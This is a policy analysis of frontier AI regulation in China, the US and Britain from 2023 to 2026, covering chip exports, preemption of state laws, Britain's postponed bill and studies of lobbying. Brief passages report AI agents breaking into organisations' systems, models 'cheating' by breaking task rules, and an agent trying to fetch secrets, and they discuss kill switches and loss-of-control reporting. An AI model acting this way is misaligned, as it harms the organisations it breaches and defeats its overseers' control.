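Chinese developers also have to satisfy regulators. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, their services should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Providers have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 includes a general provision on AI research and risk.

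This procedure is closer to a licence than anything in American law, but it has a different purpose. The 2024 standard mainly concerns political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system without registering it. China's rules therefore give little assurance that China would match American precautions against catastrophe. But they weaken the claim that any check before release would be ruinous, because DeepSeek and Alibaba came close to the frontier under them.

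### Selling chips to the rival

Washington can influence the race directly through chip exports. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That month, Trump used the race with China to justify his order against state laws.

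By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had yet shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. The policy may therefore have had little effect on China's computing power so far.

Selling China hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would do far more to narrow America's lead than California's requirement that developers publish a safety plan. There is a case for the sales, because they give Chinese developers less reason to buy from Huawei and the revenue helps Nvidia develop its next products. But it is hard to defend them and also claim that the lead is too fragile to survive the state law.

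The main tensions are between the administration's own policies, and between Nvidia and some of its customers. OpenAI wanted to keep strict controls on chips for China, and Anthropic wanted to extend them to the H20, which is weaker than the H200. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

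### Fifty sets of rules, or none

Developers also argued that differing state laws would be unworkable. At least 38 states had some kind of AI law by January 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that industry-funded political groups made a single national framework their main demand in the 2026 elections and argued that 50 separate regimes would help China in the AI race.

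Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, illustrated the problem at a debate in December 2026 with laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers also expected differing definitions of AI products to create uncertainty, and small businesses to bear particularly heavy costs. These difficulties are real, but they mostly concern online services and uses of AI, and are much smaller for the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which are similar to one another. None of the three requires a developer to get approval for a model, so Trump's complaint that companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states" does not apply to them, though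 it may be a fair objection to the permits needed for data centres.

The main reply to the patchwork argument was that no federal standard existed to replace the state laws, so overriding them would have left frontier developers with only voluntary commitments and general law. Supporters of preemption can point to other industries, and Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* discusses two of them. Congress restricted states' power to set emission standards for new cars, but within a system of federal standards. It also stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes when it deregulated them, so preemption does not always bring new federal rules. But the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate aircraft safety, and frontier AI had no equivalent regulator.

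### The moratorium and the vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate could pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions affected federal spending or revenue. So Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, linked the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the House's version or to the idea of a moratorium.

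Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. The compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and personal likeness. Blackburn withdrew her support within days because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

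Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise failed, and others had little reason to defend it once it was sure to lose. Still, Republican control of both chambers and support from the largest technology companies were not enough to pass it. State officials from both parties wanted to keep their powers, and the proposal offered the public no new federal protection in return.

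### Preemption without Congress

Supporters tried again that autumn, and Congress again declined to pass a moratorium. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which used the powers of federal agencies instead. As Farmer (2026) explains in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*, it directed

- the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws;
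- the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for some broadband money;
- other agencies to consider making grants conditional on states not enforcing laws that conflicted with federal policy.

The order could not repeal any state law. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption would require an act of Congress. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. Its lawyers can argue that a state law burdens trade between states, violates the Constitution in some other way or conflicts with existing federal regulations. The last argument is hard to make against a frontier safety law because few federal rules cover the subject.

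In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides the parts of state laws, such as Colorado's, that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no power to override state law.

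The Colorado law concerned discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and health care. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok said and would apply to any system that affected even one Colorado resident. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, claiming that the law itself authorised discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to consumers. The case may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already delayed it once.

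xAI also sued Minnesota in July over a ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case, and Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that it sided with the company. The court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. It is difficult to see how a ban on such images could affect a race with China, so the federal campaign against state laws has extended well beyond its main justification.

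A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have preempted some state laws for three years and created federal duties for developers. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. As of 29 November, Congress had enacted no statute overriding state AI laws, and neither the task force's suits nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling that overrode one.

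## Britain: promised investment and a postponed law, 2024 to 2026

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later it had not introduced such a law. In that time ministers announced tens of billions of pounds of investment from American technology companies, so Britain is a good test of whether promised investment leads to lighter regulation.

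| Date | Frontier AI law | Investment and company agreements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech, which lists the government's plans for legislation, promises to seek "appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models | – |
| November 2024 | The technology secretary says a bill will come in 2025 | – |
| January and February 2025 | Ministers hold the bill back | AI growth plan; memorandum with Anthropic |
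| June and July 2025 | Ministers plan a wider bill, for 2026 at the earliest | Agreements with Google and OpenAI |
| September 2025 | No bill | Tech Prosperity Deal, £31 billion of company pledges and Stargate UK |
| December 2025 | No bill | Washington suspends the Tech Prosperity Deal |
| April and May 2026 | Ministers do not back an emergency shutdown power | OpenAI pauses Stargate UK |
| September and October 2026 | The AI minister rejects a separate bill, but the government adds an AI clause to a cyber security bill | OpenAI and Anthropic offer a biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits |

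### The frontier bill

The government first planned a short bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that it would turn developers' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties and give more independence to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back to align with the new Trump administration. By June they were planning a larger one that would also cover copyright. SEC Newgate, a consultancy, wrote that this "comprehensive" bill might not arrive until mid-2026, and that more than 100 MPs and peers had joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

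Keir Starmer's government also worked on compulsory testing before release, but the work lapsed, the Guardian reported on 18 September 2026. In public, ministers pointed to existing laws. In a written answer in February 2026, Baroness Lloyd listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules that applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of these rules requires developers to test a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

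By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, and AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI. That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and restrict its "precursors", the resources someone could use to develop it. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the text. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent" or otherwise defeat human authorities. This describes the danger better than a compute threshold does, but officials would have to judge an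 ability they cannot reliably test. Bills from individual MPs also seldom become law without government support.

Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, said at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

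John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese's publishers that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train on its own material or on works it has licensed. If it copies works without permission, their owners can sue, but it has probably not committed a crime. The owners may struggle to sue in Britain if the training happened abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped its claim over training against the developer Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

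Even if Narayan had the law right, copyright would give little protection against catastrophe. It applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, and people in Britain already use models that American companies train in America. His argument is a partial reply to Sobel's ban on building superintelligence, but not to the manifesto's promise, which concerned the companies that make the most powerful models.

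### What the companies promised

Growth had been the main aim of British AI policy since January 2025. In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a review of the policy's first year, Starmer wrote that AI could raise productivity and create opportunities in every part of the country.

Individual developers committed to very little in their agreements with the government. Anthropic's memorandum of February 2025 and OpenAI's of July 2025 are not legally binding and specify no sum of money. They mostly concern the use of the companies' models in public services, although OpenAI also said it would explore investing in data centres. Google's cloud business agreed to help train up to 100,000 civil servants.

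The large pledges came in September 2025, when President Trump made a state visit and the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. Alongside it, ministers announced £31 billion of investment by American technology companies. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of this for 2025 to 2028, but only about half of its pledge was for capital spending, such as data centres. The rest was for running its British operations. A good part of the total was not due until after 2026.

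Google pledged £5 billion over two years, including a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, which it opened that week. The data centre is the clearest example of promised investment being delivered, but Google had already announced it in January 2024.

Stargate UK was a plan by OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British data centre company, to run OpenAI's models in Britain. The partners did not give a total cost. OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. In April 2026 it paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation. The US government had suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal in December 2025 over wider trade disputes, though the companies' pledges did not formally depend on it.

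In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* promised £100 million of public money for a biosecurity laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats, with "up to £200 million in AI model credits" from OpenAI and Anthropic. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* described the laboratory as backed by up to £200 million from the two companies, which makes the offer sound like cash, but credits are prepaid use of a company's models. If running the models costs the companies 40% of the list price, £200 million of credits would cost them £80 million, or less if the scientists don't use them all.

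The credits were new and may be valuable to researchers, but they cannot pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. They also tie the laboratory to two foreign suppliers, although Narayan said in the same announcement that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". Most of the wider package was public spending, including another £120 million for AISI. The industry association techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, according to its *Budget Bytes*. A well-funded institute that tests models by agreement suits the industry because it provides expertise without imposing duties.

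### Whether investment explains the delay

None of the published agreements with developers makes investment conditional on the absence of a frontier law. The closest thing to direct evidence of a link is a Guardian report from June 2025 that ministers had delayed the original bill partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is the newspaper's account of their motives, not a statement by ministers. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, mentions a "perception" that the government is eager for investment from large technology companies, which is weaker evidence still.

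The £31 billion in investment pledges cannot have caused the bill's first delay, because ministers had put the bill off by February 2025, seven months before the pledges were announced. The hope of attracting them might have. Ministers also did not bring the bill back when the investment ran into trouble in December 2025 and April 2026, so either they still hoped for the money or something else was holding the bill back. In October 2026, the government proposed its first legal power over AI agents within a week of announcing the developers' credits, which is hard to explain if the credits were given in return for inaction.

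Alignment with Washington explains the first delay at least as well as investment does. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. American pressure was still a factor in September 2026, when Burnham called for a single set of global principles on AI and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because most of the investors were American and their pledges accompanied a deal between the two governments.

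The copyright dispute helps to explain why the bill grew and took longer. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected, and musicians, writers and newspapers fought the idea through much of 2025. Once ministers had added copyright to the bill, a law for a handful of companies had to wait for a settlement with all the creative industries. But ministers chose to add it, and they did so after the bill had already been delayed once.

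Changes of government also caused some disruption. Kyle left his post in September 2025, Burnham took over in the summer of 2026, and the technology department then ceased to exist, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes. New ministers often review what they inherit, which may be why the work on compulsory testing lapsed. But Burnham could have revived it. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a worsening geopolitical environment. The Conservative opposition put little pressure on him. Its AI spokesman, Ben Spencer, told ministers to "cut burdens on British firms" while keeping AISI's early access to models.

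The evidence suggests that ministers wanted good relations with AI companies and with Washington, and that a frontier bill put both at risk. No document shows that a particular investment pledge led to a delay in the bill.

### What AISI can do

AISI is a research body within government, not a regulator. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, try to get around their safeguards and tell developers what they find. They also publish research on trends. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cites their finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five. They have also studied how models "cheat" by breaking a task's rules to finish it.

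AISI has no legal power to demand a model, order a repair or stop a release. Developers cooperate because they get skilled testing at public expense and can cite it as evidence of care, but they can refuse. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, and said it was available only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

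Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. The concern is reasonable for a model that can find software flaws, but the delay could make British tests less useful. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before release and the American tests take four, AISI has only two weeks to find faults that the developer could still fix.

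In October Narayan said the government had worked with the White House "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Business Standard calls AISI the best-funded government AI body in the world, but its access to models still depends on the companies' consent and, in practice, on the US government's. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but a small safety staff.

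A British law could help with reluctant developers by making testing a condition of selling a model in the country. Some might then keep models out of Britain, as they have occasionally done because of data protection rules. The law would also have no effect on an American export ban like the one earlier in 2026, when the US government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

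Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords, nevertheless proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. They would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had become the main vehicle for AI legislation because there was no frontier bill.

### The cyber security bill and its AI clause

The Bill updates rules from 2018 that require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, to protect their computer systems. According to the Lords debate of 14 July published by Westminster Brief, it extends them to large data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized IT service providers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties apply to the organisations that hackers might attack and to their suppliers, not to AI developers as such.

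In May 2026 Sobel, with the support of 11 MPs, had tried to go further by proposing a "kill switch" that would have let ministers shut down a data centre or AI system posing a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises, but could have challenged an order in the High Court. The government did not endorse the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The power would have covered only machines in Britain, so it could not have stopped a model running on American servers.

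The Bill reached the Lords on 17 June (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the Bill and look at how organisations could report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). In a speech about the plans, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and urged developers not to release systems they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

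The government partly answered her on 19 October, when it tabled an AI clause. The clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives its purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing a repeat. Ministers will add detail through regulations after consulting industry. Parliament can usually accept or reject such regulations but not amend them, so MPs will have little chance to change decisions that determine much of the clause's effect.

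Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives ministers. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and punish those that refuse. On her reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. She thinks these powers could slow British access to foreign models that the country needs for its cyber defence. That week, British officials were working with OpenAI to contain a flaw in the programming language PHP that OpenAI's technology had helped to find, which supported her point about dependence.

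Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. He works for HelmGuard, which monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but his example shows what the clause would miss. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. Since there was no incident, the clause would not apply, and companies report near misses voluntarily if at all. The minister could not immediately give the Labour MP Chi Onwurah a case the clause would cover, and said he might have to reply by letter.

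Smith and Miller may both be partly right, since Smith is mainly concerned with which companies the clause could cover and Miller with when it would apply. The clause could cover a foreign developer if the regulations are broad, but the words Miller quotes apply only after something has gone wrong. If an escaped agent disrupted a British hospital, the government could investigate why, but those words would not have let it demand a test beforehand. The bill that Kyle described in 2024 was meant to give it that power.

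The Lords added the clause, and MPs then debated the amended Bill. It had not become law by 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, ministers were planning a further amendment to require a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI. He said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they managed risks. British law did not yet require either of frontier developers.

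## How developers seek to influence policy, and with what results, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 researchers and journalists have documented many attempts by developers to influence policy but very few effects. Attempts usually produce records, such as lobbying filings, letters and donations, but effects are harder to establish because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the pressure. This problem affects most research on AI lobbying, and Britain's postponed bill is one example.

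### The channels of influence

Developers seek to influence policy most directly through lobbying. In 2021 Google asked the European Commission to make clear that the AI Act would not cover open-source software, which anyone may inspect, use and change. The final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not those for high-risk or banned uses. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) presents the exemption as the EU granting Google's request. But independent programmers and universities also stood to gain from it, so it is unclear how much Google's request mattered.

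American companies report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The table gives figures for OpenAI and Anthropic from Quartz (2026) and earlier figures for larger companies from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | April to June 2026 | $1.2 million |
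| Meta | July to September 2025 | $5.8 million |
| Amazon | July to September 2025 | $4.4 million |
| Google | July to September 2025 | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | July to September 2025 | $2.0 million |

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent about $2.2 million. Their combined spending in the second quarter was roughly double what it was a year earlier, and Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The larger companies still spend more, but they also lobby on privacy, taxes and trade, and the filings do not show how much they spent on each subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts total spending on AI-related lobbying in 2025, across all clients, at almost $130 million. Fortune (2026)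 counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Federal filings don't cover lobbying in state capitals, where the American frontier AI laws have passed. They also contain little about personal access, such as the Nvidia chief executive's conversations with the administration before it allowed H200 sales to China.

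An organisation can also draft a bill, known as model legislation, and find a legislator to introduce it. For example, ControlAI, a group that wants stricter rules, drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in Britain. In the disputes over frontier laws, developers have mostly sought changes to other people's bills. They can also publish a practice that legislators later copy. A think-tank executive interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy essentially set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish safety frameworks, as several were already doing voluntarily.

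Staff also move between government and industry. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first AI Insight Forum, a meeting Schumer organised for senators in 2023. The aide may have helped, but Microsoft, as OpenAI's main partner, might have had two seats anyway. Outside organisations also sometimes pay for government posts. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that experts bring the industry's views with them, or that they recognise unworkable rules.

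Developers also fund research through the AI Safety Fund, to which Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute. Its first grants went to independent researchers studying subjects such as how to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The work is useful, but the companies gain some influence over which questions receive attention. Academics also often need a company's computers to study large models. The former congressional staffer pointed out that a company need not pay anyone to change their mind, because it can support people who already agree with it.

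Finally, developers control much of the information that officials need. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed less than it had about earlier models, even though other developers still commonly published such details. Government testing only partly fills these gaps. Yew and Judge note that Britain's AISI often keeps its test results private, citing security and intellectual property.

### Three studies of influence

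Wei and colleagues carried out 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, with congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

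Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. One example is presenting AI as a race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, control of information in nine and influence over the media in seven. The status of technology executives, whose company politicians enjoy and whose expertise they trust, also came up in seven.

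Most of the interviewees did not think regulatory capture had already occurred in American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would shut out competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers to new companies hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

These numbers count the experts who considered a channel important and don't measure how much it changed policy. The researchers found some interviewees through people they knew, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews predate the veto of SB 1047 and the attempts to block state laws. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel in early 2024, but two years later the industry's election spending was conspicuous. The experts proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might well have disagreed about whether a particular policy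 harmed the public.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles. They searched for 27 "capture mechanisms", which they had compiled from earlier research and press reports. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had already put together on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

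The paper identifies 249 instances, most commonly attempts to shape public debate and what it calls "elusion of law", which includes breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers considered a justification for capture. The most frequent was "regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16% of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

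Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports, so its apparent frequency depends heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying often happens in private, so Reuters may also have missed some of it. The two readers initially identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. Discussion can correct oversights, but this much disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

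The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining about unfair treatment, and a company can do both without changing any official's mind. Birhane and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Yet they call capture an emergency and refer to "government complicity" in their title, which goes well beyond what a count of news reports can support. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics for other researchers to test. The researchers presented it at a conference that they say large technology companies have sponsored, so industry sponsorship does not always silence critics.

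American agencies often invite written comments before they make a rule or issue guidance. One theory, known as information capture, holds that companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than officials or other groups can handle. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to identify the sources each comment cited.

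Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also saw a conflict between businesses' sparse citations and the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

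Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how much information a comment provides. A developer can describe unpublished test results without citing anything, and those results may matter more to an official than ten published papers. The business category also includes companies other than frontier developers. To concentrate on substantive comments, the study excluded attachments shorter than two pages. This and further filtering reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. Individuals had written most of the short comments, so the study provides little evidence about how ordinary people take part.

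None of the three studies measures an effect on policy. Tran and colleagues note that many of the proposals they examined have not led to any regulation, so they had no outcome to test. They cite research on federal rules outside AI, and some of it found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on the final text. A study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials may therefore acknowledge a company's argument in detail and still reject it. For frontier AI, the best evidence of an effect is still the California legislature's analysis of SB 53, which listed changes made to satisfy opponents.

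### Safety as an argument against rules

Developers can also influence regulation through their safety work. Yew and Judge adapt a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law by designing a product so that the law may not apply, for instance by training a model on artificial data in the hope of escaping privacy or copyright rules. It changes a law by persuading legislators to write a different one. Yew and Judge argue that testing models for danger can be a way of changing the law, because it directs attention towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

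The main example is the claim that the science of testing is "nascent". OpenAI used the word in 2023 when it urged the US government to help develop better tests. In its response to SB 1047 a year later, Anthropic said the state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies relied on tests in their own safety frameworks to decide which precautions a model needed. Companies and governments then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary frameworks more credible while binding rules are delayed until the science matures.

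The two positions can be consistent. A test that catches some dangers is useful to a developer even if it is too unreliable for a court to base a penalty on. But if the tests cannot show that a model is safe, neither can a developer's assurance. The argument therefore supports flexible rules, but like Newsom's call for evidence, it gives little reason to reject audits or disclosure, and it does not justify leaving the decision to companies.

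Yew and Judge offer an interpretation of how safety techniques can serve companies' interests. They say they are not claiming that the techniques fail or that companies promote them insincerely, and they do not measure whether any legislator was persuaded. Anthropic's record only partly fits their argument, because the company concluded that the amended SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm and later supported SB 53.

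### The 2026 election as a test

The congressional elections of November 2026 tested developers' political spending more visibly. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Public First was set up a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Both are networks with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

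The comparison below draws on *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026), and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and stricter oversight |
| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, $25 million in 2026 | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, millions to a linked non-profit |
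| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the report | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic made the gift on the condition that the non-profit not spend it on elections. But a gift that pays for an organisation's other work can free up other donations for campaigning.

#### How much the networks spent

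Published totals range from about $50 million to $117 million, largely because they cover different things. Sledge found from official campaign finance records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, a figure that excludes the general election. Stan cites a tracker by the writer Molly White that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Adding Bloomberg's figures for the two networks gives at least $117 million.

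Part of the $38 million gap comes from races outside Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, and a tracker of House and Senate seats would not include this. The rest may be staff, polling and general advertising, which a group can include in its own total but which do not count as spending on a particular candidate. The available figures do not confirm this. The $79 million figure better measures spending on congressional races, while the $117 million figure is closer to the total cost of the two campaigns.

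Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, much more than either total. Musk owns a frontier developer, but he has many other political and business interests, so his spending cannot be treated as AI lobbying. Fairshake spent $166 million.

#### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, roughly four times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in half a year. Sledge, using official records, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks.

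Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The result was Leading the Future's best-known success, but it is weak evidence that money defeated regulation. Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lost. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and voters may have preferred him for reasons unrelated to AI. Without the advertising, Bores might have won, or he might have attracted less attention and finished further behind.

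A campaign like this can still discourage other politicians from proposing strict laws, even if it does little to change votes. That effect is hard to detect, since a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. Illinois enacted its audit law the month after the primary, but the bill may already have been too far along for the result to affect it.

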